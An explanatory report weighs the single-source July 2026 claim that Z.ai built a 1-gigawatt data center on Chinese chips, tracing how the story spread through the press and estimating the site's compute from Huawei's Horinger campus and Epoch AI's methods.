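# Z.ai's 1-gigawatt AI data center built on Chinese chips

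## Z.ai, AI chips and what a gigawatt measures

On 20 July 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing one unnamed person, that the Chinese AI developer Z.ai had finished a 1-gigawatt data center whose AI chips are all Chinese-made and had switched part of it on. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, which relayed Bloomberg's report, says that Z.ai will train its GLM models there and has built or operates several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each.

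### The company

Z.ai began in 2019 as a spin-off from Tsinghua University in Beijing. It is called Zhipu in China and adopted the brand Z.ai abroad in July 2025. Its registered English name was Knowledge Atlas Technology until July 2026, when the Hong Kong companies registry recorded it as Z.AI Co., Ltd., according to the company's notice, *Change of the English Name of the Company* (2026). It was China's largest independent developer of large AI models by 2024 revenue, according to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised on its stock market listing.

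Its main product is the GLM (General Language Model) family of large language models, which write text and computer code. The models are open-weight, meaning that Z.ai publishes them for anyone with enough hardware to download and run. The flagship at the time of the July report was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai also runs the models itself and charges for access through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to them. By August the API had nearly 7 million registered users, about 2 million more than in early July, according to TechNode's *Zhipu's API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026).

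Z.ai needs a lot of computing to serve those users, and in February 2026 it ran short and had to restrict new sign-ups. Reuters' *Zhipu Accelerates Pivot to Chinese Chips Amid that Nation's AI Boom* (2026) reports that Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said in March 2026 that the company was speeding up its use of Chinese chips to meet the rise in demand. Nvidia's chips were not a legal option because in January 2025 the US government had put Z.ai on its Entity List, a register of organisations to which controlled American exports need a licence.

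Z.ai found money more easily. It raised about $555 million when it listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, becoming the first developer of large language models to go public, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. A second share sale, which Linklaters announced a week before the July report, raised about $4 billion more. Even so, it is unusual for a model developer in China to have its own gigawatt site. The Standard notes that cloud and telecom companies such as Alibaba and China Telecom remain the main builders of computing infrastructure there.

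### What the chips do

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the input text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter in use. Most of these operations do not depend on one another's results, so a suitable machine can do many thousands at once.

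AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* defines accelerators, or AI chips, as devices that are particularly efficient at parallel computation and therefore far more effective for AI than an ordinary computer's general-purpose processor (CPU). Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, and Huawei's Ascend is the largest Chinese line. For the gigawatt site, a "Chinese chip" means an accelerator that a Chinese company designed and sells, even if some of its parts came from abroad.

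Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI computing, describes two core components in an accelerator. The logic die does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the logic die, holds the data and moves it in and out of the die through thousands of tiny wires. The arithmetic units are idle when the memory is too slow to keep them supplied with data.

Companies use these chips first to train a model and then to run it. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model works through trillions of tokens, predicting each next one, while the training software adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers may fine-tune it on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces whatever scored well. For GLM-5.3,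 Z.ai kept the 743-billion-parameter base model of GLM-5.2 and improved the post-training. A company that claims to have trained a model on Chinese chips may have used them for only one of these stages.

Inference, or serving, means running the finished model to answer users, and it has two stages. During prefill, the chips process the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decode, they produce the answer token by token, and at each step they must reread the model's parameters from memory, along with stored data about the conversation so far. Decode therefore depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and logic.

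Many recent models, including GLM-5.2, are mixture-of-experts models. Their parameters are divided into many blocks, called "experts", and the model uses only a few of them for each token. This greatly reduces the arithmetic, but all the experts must stay in memory because the next token may need any of them. At one byte per parameter, a model with 743 billion parameters takes up 743 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take ten H100s.

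A cluster is a group of accelerators that can work on one job over a shared network. The biggest training jobs need tens of thousands of chips, and the larger the cluster, the more time the chips can lose waiting for data from one another. A company doesn't necessarily own the clusters it uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* distinguishes the computing a developer uses from the computing it owns, and the July report's wording, "built or operates", leaves it unclear whether Z.ai owns its clusters.

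### Watts, and which watts

Builders and journalists usually give the size of a data center in watts. A watt measures how fast equipment uses electricity at a given moment, while a watt-hour measures the amount used. A site that draws 1 gigawatt (a billion watts) uses 1 gigawatt-hour in an hour and 8.76 terawatt-hours in a year. News coverage repeatedly said that a gigawatt can supply about 750,000 homes, which is a comparison of rates. ifeng's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's article, specifies that the homes draw the power "at any moment". That comes to 1.3 kilowatts per home, which is about right for an American household and several times too high for a Chinese one.

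Only part of a data center's electricity reaches the chips. Epoch AI divides the consumption into nested layers. The innermost layer is the GPUs. The next adds the rest of the server, including CPUs, storage and internal connections, and the one after that adds the switches that link servers. All of this is IT equipment, and the power it uses is the site's IT power. Total facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

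Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. Schneider Electric's *Terms and Definitions* gives the example of a PUE of 2.0, at which every watt of computing equipment needs another watt for cooling and power delivery. Large AI sites need much less overhead. Epoch AI puts total facility power at 20–50% above IT power for the 96 AI data centers in its directory.

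If Z.ai's gigawatt is total facility power, about 670 to 830 megawatts would be left for IT equipment. If it is IT power, the site would need a total supply of 1.2 to 1.5 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware and ifeng both report 1 gigawatt without specifying which it is. Either way, the site would be very big. The 96 data centers in Epoch AI's directory average 157 megawatts of IT power each, for a total of 15.1 gigawatts.

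Epoch AI uses a simple formula to get from chips to the power of a whole site:

site power = rated power of one chip × number of chips × 1.82 × PUE

The factor of 1.82 accounts for the IT equipment other than the accelerators, and Epoch AI derived it from the specifications of an Nvidia H100 server. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. Multiplying by 1.82 gives 1,274 watts of IT power per chip, and a PUE of 1.3 raises that to about 1,660 watts of facility power. A gigawatt of facility power would therefore power about 600,000 H100s, and a gigawatt of IT power about 785,000. The same formula works for a Chinese chip, with its own rated power and, strictly, its own overhead.

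All this assumes a full building, but data centers fill up in stages, and the headline number is often the planned capacity of the finished site. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Ascend chips, is a well-documented example. Epoch AI estimates the power of such sites from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its evidence in *Huawei Horinger* (2026) for when a building came into use includes moving fans on the cooling towers and cars parked out front. Land clearing began in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, with 42 megawatts of IT power. The campus reached 87 megawatts in May 2026 and 170 in August, and Epoch AI projects 351 megawatts for early 2028. Even the working buildings are probably not full, since Epoch AI assumes that equipment occupies only about 76% of the rack space, based on a reported figure for the district.

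Bloomberg's source described the gigawatt site as partly in operation, so its load in July was below its capacity. How far below is unknown, though the cost of such equipment is some indication. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Horinger's 170 megawatts at $6.4 billion. At that rate, a full gigawatt of IT power would cost about $38 billion, and Z.ai had raised about $4.5 billion from its two share sales. Loans, leases or a partner's money could cover the difference, and Z.ai may pay less for its chips than Epoch AI assumes. Still, the gigawatt seems more likely to have been the maximum the site could grow to than a load it was close to drawing in July.

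### From watts to computing

Even if the site were full and the gigawatt well defined, the amount of computing would depend on the chips, which differ widely in how much arithmetic they do per watt. In its coverage of the site, Tom's Hardware says Huawei's Ascend chips trail Nvidia's Blackwell generation in performance per watt, so a gigawatt of them yields less computing. The gap between successive generations from one company can also be large. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell.

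Analysts therefore need a unit of computing as well as a unit of power, and the usual one is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* sets out the calculation:

H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Peak speed here is the largest number of operations per second that the chip can do on 8-bit numbers, a compact format now common in both training and inference. It is the "dense" speed, which excludes the higher figures quoted for some chips that can skip zeros. By this measure, Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Huawei's Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100. A whole site's H100e can be calculated from its total speed. Epoch AI puts Horinger at 1.60 × 10²⁰ operations per second, and dividing that by an H100's speed of about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ gives about 81,000 H100e.

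Data centers with the same power capacity can differ widely in computing capacity. Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei, in Hebei province, has 169 megawatts of IT power, practically the same as Horinger. Yet Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) puts its computing capacity at 32,000 H100e, two-fifths of Horinger's. The difference is due to the chip, which Epoch AI believes is the Nvidia H20. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market and reduced its computing speed to satisfy US export rules.

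The H20 also shows that H100-equivalents (H100e) can understate a chip's value for serving models. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic performance but gave it very high memory bandwidth. An H20 counts as only about 0.15 H100e, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably more powerful than an H100 for serving, because decoding uses the memory more heavily than the arithmetic units. Zhangbei's 32,000 H100e would be about 210,000 H20s, and the site may be worth several times what its H100e figure suggests for answering users' questions. Ranking sites by H100e is a better guide to training than to serving, and *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026) reports that Z.ai plans to use the gigawatt site for both.

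The H100e unit also leaves out networking. Ten thousand chips have the same H100e score whether they sit in separate warehouses or share a fast network, though only the networked ones could train a large model together. Software also affects how much of the peak speed a user gets. The share of peak arithmetic that goes into the model's own calculations is called utilization, often written MFU, and a cluster at 20% does half the useful work of an equally rated one at 40%. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips probably do worse in practice than their H100e score implies, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. Chang reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Z.ai bought XCore Sigma, a company whose software helps raise the utilization of AI chips from different makers.

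Epoch AI has since tried to improve the measure for inference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposed an index that counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applied the index to chip sales and found that capacity for serving AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic, the basis of the H100-equivalent, had grown 2.6-fold.

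## What was reported in July 2026, and by whom

Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that construction of Z.ai's data center was finished and that part of the site was running. It also reported that the site had a capacity of 1 gigawatt, that all its AI chips were Chinese, and that Z.ai intended to use it to develop the GLM models. Everything in the report about the site came from one unnamed person, described only as familiar with the matter. The fullest accounts of Bloomberg's article by other outlets mention no document, photograph or second source.

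### One person's account

A data center can be both "finished" and "partly operating" because it fills up in stages. Tom's Hardware points out that China can build the shell of a gigawatt site much faster than it can make the chips to fill it.

Outlets relaying the story disagree on whether "only Chinese chips" describes the equipment already there or the plan. Tom's Hardware writes that Z.ai has stocked the site only with Chinese chips. ServerNews' *Z.AI построила гигантский ИИ ЦОД исключительно на китайских ускорителях* (2026), a Russian account of the same article, says the data center provides for the use of only Chinese chips. 中财网's *Z.AI建成1吉瓦数据中心仅用国产芯片 股价涨37%* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, says Z.ai "plans" to use only such chips. If much of the equipment had yet to arrive, the claim must have been at least partly about Z.ai's plans.

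The reports differ less on the site's purpose. The Standard's *Zhipu AIs stocks surge 40pc on its Chinese chip powered data center* says the site mainly provides computing for developing GLM, while other accounts add that Z.ai will serve the models from it.

The source did not disclose the site's location, cost or construction time, according to Tom's Hardware. The source also did not name the chip supplier, and the Tom's Hardware article does not give the number of chips at the site. The location is probably the most important omission because it would let outsiders check the rest. Epoch AI, for example, could track the growth of Huawei's Horinger campus in satellite images because it knew where to look.

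Bloomberg's earlier reporting on Z.ai from unnamed people has held up, which is one reason to take the July report seriously. Earlier that month, Bloomberg had reported that Z.ai was on track for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue (ARR), meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. By August the figure was $1.6 billion, according to *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026), a report on Z.ai's half-year results by the business news outlet Caixin (财新网). However, Bloomberg had only one source for the data center, compared with several for the revenue forecast.

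### How the wording changed

According to Tom's Hardware, the source in the July report also said that Z.ai "has now built or operates" several clusters with more than 10,000 chips each, and ifeng has the same wording in Chinese. The claim covers the whole company, so some of the clusters may be at the gigawatt site and others may be in data centers Z.ai doesn't own. Neither outlet, in reporting the source's words, says whether the chips in these clusters are Chinese. An older cluster might contain Nvidia chips, because Z.ai could still buy some before the US government put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

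Headlines and summaries soon dropped these distinctions. The Tom's Hardware headline announces the gigawatt site and then says that Z.ai "now runs" multiple 10,000-chip clusters with "zero Nvidia silicon", so readers would naturally assume the clusters are part of the site. The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* describes the clusters under the heading "What was built" and adds that none of their chips are Nvidia's. A few lines later it calls the site a "1GW cluster", which is a much stronger claim than the source's because a data center may hold many separate clusters. TechNode's short item keeps the site and the clusters separate, but it states both as fact and credits Bloomberg without mentioning that Bloomberg had a single unnamed source.

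The site's rank also changed between reports. ifeng called it one of the largest server hubs built by any Chinese AI company, while ServerNews called it one of the largest built by Z.ai, a much more modest claim. On the day of the July report, Darth Sahara (2026) wrote in *Санкции США больше не мешают масштабировать обучение моделей* that US sanctions no longer hinder the scaling of model training. Bloomberg's source is not known to have said this.

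Late on 21 July, the Chinese financial site 中财网 wrote that the facility had at least 10,000 Chinese chips installed. It gave no source, and ifeng and Tom's Hardware, which relayed the news in more detail, did not include the figure. The site also wrote in the same short item that Z.ai has built several clusters, each with more than 10,000 Chinese chips. The writer most likely took the size of one cluster and applied it to the site, perhaps reasoning that at least one of the clusters must be there. The figure is not a count of the chips on site, and 10,000 chips that each used as much power as an Nvidia H100 would draw less than 2% of a gigawatt.

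### The Chinese reports of 21 July

On 21 July several Chinese outlets ran the story without crediting Bloomberg. *盘中涨超20%！智谱落地1GW级国产AI算力数据中心，完成收购中科加禾* (澎湃新闻, 2026), from the Shanghai news site The Paper, says its reporter "learned" of the data center. Beijing News used the same verb in *智谱收购中科加禾，并落地1GW级国产AI算力数据中心* (罗, 2026). STAR Market Daily, a financial newspaper, stated the news as fact in an item that the technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) relayed at 09:30 as *智谱AI落地1GW国产算力中心，同步完成对中科加禾的收购*. The July report would have solid confirmation if the three newsrooms had each learned of the site independently.

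But the three texts are nearly identical. Each reports in the same words that Z.ai has a "1GW-class" data center with only Chinese AI chips and has completed its purchase of the software company XCore Sigma. Each then judges that the two moves fill gaps in the supply of computing and in getting the most out of it. Securities Times (证券时报) had already published the passage at 09:17, in *智谱1GW算力、顶尖Infra相继落子 下一代布局渐明*. By 10:38 the financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) was crediting the news to another outlet, Yicai, in *智谱股价一度涨19%，落地1GW级算力数据中心建设，全部采用国产AI芯片*.

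The outlets attributed the shared passage to different people:

| Outlet | Credit for the news of the site | Credit for the judgement on the two moves |
|---|---|---|
| 证券时报 (Securities Times) | "Media reports" | Analysts |
| 钛媒体 (relaying STAR Market Daily) | None | People familiar with the matter |
| 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) | Its reporter "learned" | Analysts who told its reporter |
| 罗 (Beijing News) | Its reporter "learned" | None |

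The four newsrooms probably edited the same handout, since they are unlikely to have heard the same long sentence independently from different sources. The handout's author is very unlikely to have copied everything from Bloomberg, because ifeng's detailed account of the July report does not mention XCore Sigma. The praise for Z.ai's strategy suggests that the handout came from the company or someone working for it. If so, the Chinese reports suggest that Z.ai was happy for the story to spread, but they do not independently confirm it.

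The four reports also claim less than the July report does. None of them says that part of the site is running. They describe the construction with the verb *luodi* (落地), literally "to land on the ground", which Chinese writers use when a plan becomes reality. It can describe a project that is complete or one that has just started. 澎湃新闻 opens by saying that Z.ai is "starting" to build data centers for computing on Chinese chips.

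The *South China Morning Post* may well have had its own sources, since its reporter, Chang, cites "people familiar with the matter" and later "the interviewees", both in the plural. However, the article's description of XCore Sigma follows the Chinese text closely, listing compilers, runtime systems and inference engines, then better use of chips, lower inference costs and faster deployment, in the same order. The article also contains little about the site that could not have come from Bloomberg or the handout. The whole story could have come from one or two people at or near Z.ai.

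### What Z.ai has said since

Chang reports that Z.ai did not immediately respond when the *South China Morning Post* asked for comment on 21 July. The Next Web also writes that the company did not respond to a request for comment and has not confirmed the details about the chips.

Z.ai could have discussed the site on 31 August, when it published its half-year results and held a call with investors. Three accounts of the results and the call discuss the company's computing, but none mentions a gigawatt data center or names a location, owner or landlord. One of them, 东方财富网's *期内亏损收窄 智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争* (2026), carries a Yicai report that Xiao Lei, the secretary of Z.ai's board, told investors that the company's computing came from its own clusters, leasing and purchased services.

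Z.ai's accounts suggest that it was paying others for a lot of its computing. Its cost of sales rose from 95 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 702 million yuan in the first half of 2026, mainly because of fees for computing services, according to 李 (2026), in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*. These figures end in June, before the July report. They are consistent with Z.ai also being a tenant at the gigawatt site, but they are not evidence that it is.

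In its results, Z.ai said that it was serving a model called GLM-5.3-Flash on a cluster of roughly 100,000 Chinese chips. The accounts do not give the location of those chips, so they cannot be assumed to be at the gigawatt site. Xiao also warned that adding up chips does not show how much computing a company really has. He said Z.ai cares about "effective computing", meaning the capacity that it has installed, can schedule reliably and can keep running for long periods, and that ends up producing useful tokens. The July report gave the site's power but no figure for effective computing.

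Z.ai held another call for investors and analysts on 16 September. According to a post on ifeng from the technology site Kuai Keji, the company said that computing supply was no longer the main short-term limit on its revenue growth. The post links the improvement to fundraising, reporting that Z.ai loosened its limits on users after raising money in July and that supply steadied after it raised about $5 billion more in September, most of it for computing. The post does not mention a new data center coming into use, which would also help explain the change.

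On the same call, Z.ai gave an example of what an investment in computing could earn. It estimated that 30 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) would buy roughly 100,000 petaflops of computing (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). Z.ai would use 40% of this for training and research and 60% for serving customers. It said an investment of 10 billion yuan would be too small for either purpose.

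At Horinger's estimated cost per megawatt, 30 billion yuan would buy about 120 megawatts of IT power. Z.ai gave investors the 30 billion yuan figure as an illustration, not as a budget for the gigawatt site. Still, it suggests that in September management was considering investments much smaller than a full gigawatt of chips.

### The share price and the money

Z.ai's shares closed 37% higher on 21 July, at HK$1,219 (US$155), Chang reports. The Standard says they had been up more than 40% at one point, and attributes the rise to Bloomberg's report. But the shares had lost more than 40% over the preceding week, so some of the rise may have been a rebound, and the XCore Sigma purchase was also in the news that morning.

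The timing was convenient for Z.ai, whose share price had been falling. The shares were at HK$2,094 on 18 June, according to Stock Analysis' *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (HKG:2513)*. On 9 July the company arranged to sell new shares to at least six professional and institutional investors, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *PLACING OF NEW H SHARES UNDER GENERAL MANDATE* (2026). The investors paid HK$1,588 a share, about HK$31.4 billion in total, according to 李. A 37% rise to HK$1,219 implies that the shares had closed at about HK$890 on 20 July, 44% below what the investors had paid less than two weeks earlier. Even after the rebound, the shares were 23% below that price.

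Someone close to Z.ai would therefore have had a good reason to want encouraging news coverage that week. The source's motives are unknown and the July report may still be accurate, but this is a reason to want confirmation from someone who did not stand to gain from the story.

The September fundraising brought the total Z.ai had raised since January to about $9.5 billion. That is only a quarter of the estimated cost of a full gigawatt, and Z.ai also has to pay for research, staff and rented computing. Its business could not make up the difference. 财新网 reported that Z.ai lost 2.07 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 on revenue of 954 million yuan, about $140 million.

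Revenue was growing very fast, however. Z.ai calculated its August ARR of $1.6 billion by annualizing that month's revenue, according to *智谱业绩会* by the STAR Market Daily reporter 李 (2026). That implies about $133 million in August alone, nearly as much as in the first half of the year. Lenders and landlords may be willing to take a risk on a company growing that fast.

### Why the site looked like a milestone

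Ifeng called the data center a milestone in the growth of Z.ai, which wants to be a major supplier of AI to businesses and other institutions. Hsiao (2026), in *China's Z.ai reportedly powers up 1GW data center*, made the larger claim that it was a milestone in Beijing's drive to replace Nvidia's chips. China already had data centers that used only Chinese AI chips, but the ones that companies and state media had publicized were much smaller.

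In September 2025 the state broadcaster CCTV showed a data center that the telecom company China Unicom had built in the western province of Qinghai. It cost $390 million and used chips from Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *Major China AI Data Center Built Without Nividia Chips* (2025). According to a version of the story on SemiWiki, the data center is in the city of Xining, and T-Head, Alibaba's chip design unit, supplied most of the chips. If the equipment cost as much per megawatt as Horinger's, $390 million would pay for about 10 megawatts, a hundredth of the capacity in the July report.

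On 8 April 2026, Alibaba and China Telecom switched on a data center with 10,000 of T-Head's Zhenwu chips in Shaoguan, in the southern province of Guangdong. They planned to expand it to 100,000 chips. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Alibaba and China Telecom Turn On 10,000-Chip AI Data Center* called it the largest publicly confirmed deployment of Chinese AI chips. Epoch AI's estimates for Horinger suggest that Huawei was already running more, but Alibaba and China Telecom had disclosed how many chips they were using.

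| Site | First reported | Companies | Chips | Size given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xining, Qinghai | September 2025 | China Unicom | Mostly Alibaba's T-Head, plus other Chinese makes | $390 million |
| Shaoguan, Guangdong | April 2026 | Alibaba and China Telecom | Alibaba's Zhenwu | 10,000 chips, with a plan for 100,000 |
| Unknown | July 2026 | Z.ai, perhaps with an owner or landlord | Chinese, supplier unknown | 1 gigawatt of capacity |

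The companies behind the two projects also differ. Blackridge Research's *Alibaba and China Telecom Launch Data Center with 10,000 Zhenwu AI Chips* points out that Alibaba designs chips, builds data centers and develops models, so it controls everything from the hardware to the finished service. Z.ai is mainly a model developer. If it has obtained enough Chinese chips for even a modest part of a gigawatt site, then at least one chip company can supply large outside customers as well as its own projects.

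The Next Web also considers the site's declared purpose important, treating the site as "a real answer" to the open question of whether Chinese chips could train frontier models, not just run them. It concedes that building a cluster does not prove that it can train such a model as efficiently as Nvidia's chips would, and says the real test will be the next GLM model.

Z.ai's site would have needed about a sixth of its gigawatt in use to exceed the IT power of Huawei's Horinger site in August, or somewhat more if the gigawatt is total facility power.

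## How much computing a gigawatt of Chinese chips could hold

Huawei's Horinger campus is the best available basis for estimating how much computing a full gigawatt would provide. According to Tom's Hardware, the evidence points to Huawei as Z.ai's chip supplier, so it is sensible to start by assuming that Z.ai will use the same Ascend chips as Horinger.

### Estimating Horinger from its cooling

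Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which a data center has to remove as fast as the chips produce it. The size of the cooling equipment is therefore a rough guide to how much power the computers can use. In modern AI data centers this equipment is usually on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts get from a photograph to a number of megawatts. They identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure features such as the fans. They then estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using statistical relationships they found in the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The formula is:

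IT power = heat removed per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Dividing by the cooling overhead leaves out the heat from power supplies and lighting.

The method has worked well where Epoch AI could check it. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts saw seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. In other cases, the estimates were 77% to 118% of the figures Epoch AI compared them with, though it had used some of those figures to tune the method. Misidentifying the equipment can cause large errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first applied its cooling tower formula to air-cooled condensers and got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts. It now expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

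Cottier and Bye (2026) applied this method to the Huawei campus in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. The campus has three zones of three-storey buildings that are nearly identical except for their roofs. In the North zone, one building has three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and another has no visible cooling, so these buildings are unlikely to house powerful AI chips. The other two zones have four finished buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power.

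The campus is not using all 286 megawatts. One of the four buildings had shown no sign of operating. At others, a satellite image showed coloured "ghosts" around the cooling fans, which appear when the blades are turning. Counting only the 76% of rack space in use gives about 217 megawatts, and also leaving out the idle building gives the 170 megawatts that Epoch AI lists as operating.

Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from the dates. They assumed Huawei's chips go into use about four months after they are sold, and used Epoch AI's estimates of what Huawei was selling at the time. This gave a mix of Ascend 910Cs and some older 910Bs for the first building, and only 910Cs for the others. Epoch AI then calculates the number of chips by dividing a building's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the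 servers and network.

Cottier and Bye estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs were in operation, with a combined capacity of 81,000 H100e (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). They consider the estimate plausible partly because Horinger would have taken only 11% of the 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026.

### From Horinger to a full gigawatt

Horinger's totals give an average for each of its 113,000 chips:

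170 megawatts ÷ 113,000 chips ≈ 1.5 kilowatts per chip

81,000 H100e ÷ 113,000 chips ≈ 0.72 H100e per chip

A gigawatt of IT power would run about 665,000 Ascend chips at 1.5 kilowatts each, nearly three-quarters as many as all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March. Together they would have the computing capacity of 476,000 H100s. The same gigawatt could run about 785,000 H100s, so the Ascend chips would provide about 60% as much computing for the same power.

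If Z.ai's gigawatt is total facility power and the overhead is 25%, 800 megawatts would be left for IT equipment, enough for about 530,000 chips, or 380,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes by default that overhead is 20% for very large companies such as Google and Amazon, and 40% for other companies. Z.ai's site might also leave part of its rack space empty, as Horinger does.

| Meaning of the gigawatt | IT power in use | Ascend chips | H100e |
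|---|---|---|---|
| IT power, all in use | 1,000 MW | 665,000 | 476,000 |
| Facility power, 25% overhead | 800 MW | 530,000 | 380,000 |
| Facility power, 40% overhead | 714 MW | 475,000 | 340,000 |
| Facility power, 25% overhead, 76% of rack space in use | 608 MW | 405,000 | 290,000 |

The figure of 1.5 kilowatts per chip is somewhat circular. Epoch AI had no count of the chips at Horinger, so it estimated the number by assuming how much power each one needs. Dividing the power by that estimate mostly recovers the assumption.

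Another analyst's estimate is almost the same. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) examines a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, reportedly told investors that his company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham calculated that these chips could form about 42 of Huawei's CloudMatrix supernodes, each of which links 384 chips into one large machine, and would use about 23 megawatts in total. That is 1.44 kilowatts per chip, or about 695,000 chips per gigawatt, 5% more than the Horinger figure. Neither figure was measured at a working site, but their agreement makes a large error in the power per chip less likely.

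The computing capacity is less certain than the number of chips. Scaling Horinger's confidence interval proportionally to a full gigawatt gives a range of about 210,000 to 830,000 H100e. The range should be somewhat narrower for a site known to have a gigawatt of IT power and the same chips as Horinger, because part of the uncertainty about Horinger is about how much power it has.

However, Z.ai may have different chips. Huawei is constructing another building at Horinger, and Epoch AI expects it to hold about 76,000 Ascend 950DTs, a newer model. They would add about 135 megawatts and 37,000 H100e. At that rate, a gigawatt would run about 560,000 chips and provide 274,000 H100e, far less than with the older 910Cs. The total is lower partly because H100e measures only peak arithmetic. Cunningham estimates that the 950DT uses about a third as much energy per token generated as the 910C, so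 a site full of 950DTs could serve many more users than one full of 910Cs, despite its lower H100e total.

How much computing a data center holds for a given amount of power depends heavily on its chips. In November, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the power of Huawei's campus at Wuhu, in eastern China, by only 1%, from 199 to 197 megawatts, according to *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its database. But it also changed its estimate of which chips were there, and the estimated computing fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e.

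Z.ai's own figures allow a rough check on the cost. 吕 (2026), in *智谱高管：算力瓶颈缓解，ARR指引上调至30亿美元*, reports that Z.ai gave investors an example in September in which 30 billion yuan would pay for 100,000 petaflops. If these are 8-bit operations, that is about 50,000 H100e, roughly a tenth of what a full gigawatt would hold at Horinger's rate. At that price, the whole gigawatt would cost about $41 billion, close to the $38 billion that Epoch AI's cost per megawatt implies.

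Z.ai may have meant 16-bit operations, which Chinese companies often use to quote computing capacity. Chips typically do half as many of these per second, so the same money would buy twice as much computing and a full gigawatt would cost about $21 billion. That is still more than twice what Z.ai had raised from share sales by September.

### Comparison with the largest American sites

The world's largest AI data center is Colossus 2, which SpaceX runs in Memphis, Tennessee. Cottier and Bye put its computing capacity at about 14 times Horinger's. That matches the August estimate in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* of 1.11 million H100e and 946 megawatts of IT power. By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate to 1.475 million H100e, about 18 times Horinger's capacity, and 1,246 megawatts.

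If Z.ai filled a gigawatt of IT power with the same chips as Horinger, the site would have almost six times Horinger's computing and about a third of Colossus 2's. It would be the third-largest AI data center in Epoch AI's directory by power, but not among the top five by computing. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta is fifth on both lists, with 60% more computing than a full Z.ai site and about two-thirds of its power.

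| Site | IT power | H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,209 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 |
| Z.ai's site, if full of the same chips as Horinger | 1,000 MW | 476,000 | 476 |

The gap in useful computing is probably wider for training. One Nvidia B300 has about the same peak speed as 3.3 Ascend 910Cs, but Cunningham estimates that it would do the work of eight to ten in large training runs, because Ascend clusters lose more time to communication and failures. If that is right, and if all of Colossus 2's chips perform like B300s, a full Z.ai site would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity for training. For serving models, Cunningham considers a B300 equal to three to five Ascend chips. On that basis,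 Z.ai's site would have 23% to 38% of Colossus 2's capacity, so the H100e comparison is roughly right for serving.

### What the 10,000-chip clusters would need

Bloomberg's source also mentioned several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a cluster of 10,000 would draw about 15 megawatts, and five would draw about 75 megawatts, less than a tenth of a gigawatt. If Z.ai had no other chips, the site would be mostly empty even with every cluster there.

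But "more than 10,000" is a lower bound. Chinese companies use "ten-thousand-card cluster" (万卡集群) as a general label for large clusters, and the source may have been using it that way. The delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. That cluster would also fit the source's description, and at Horinger's rate it would draw 75 megawatts by itself.

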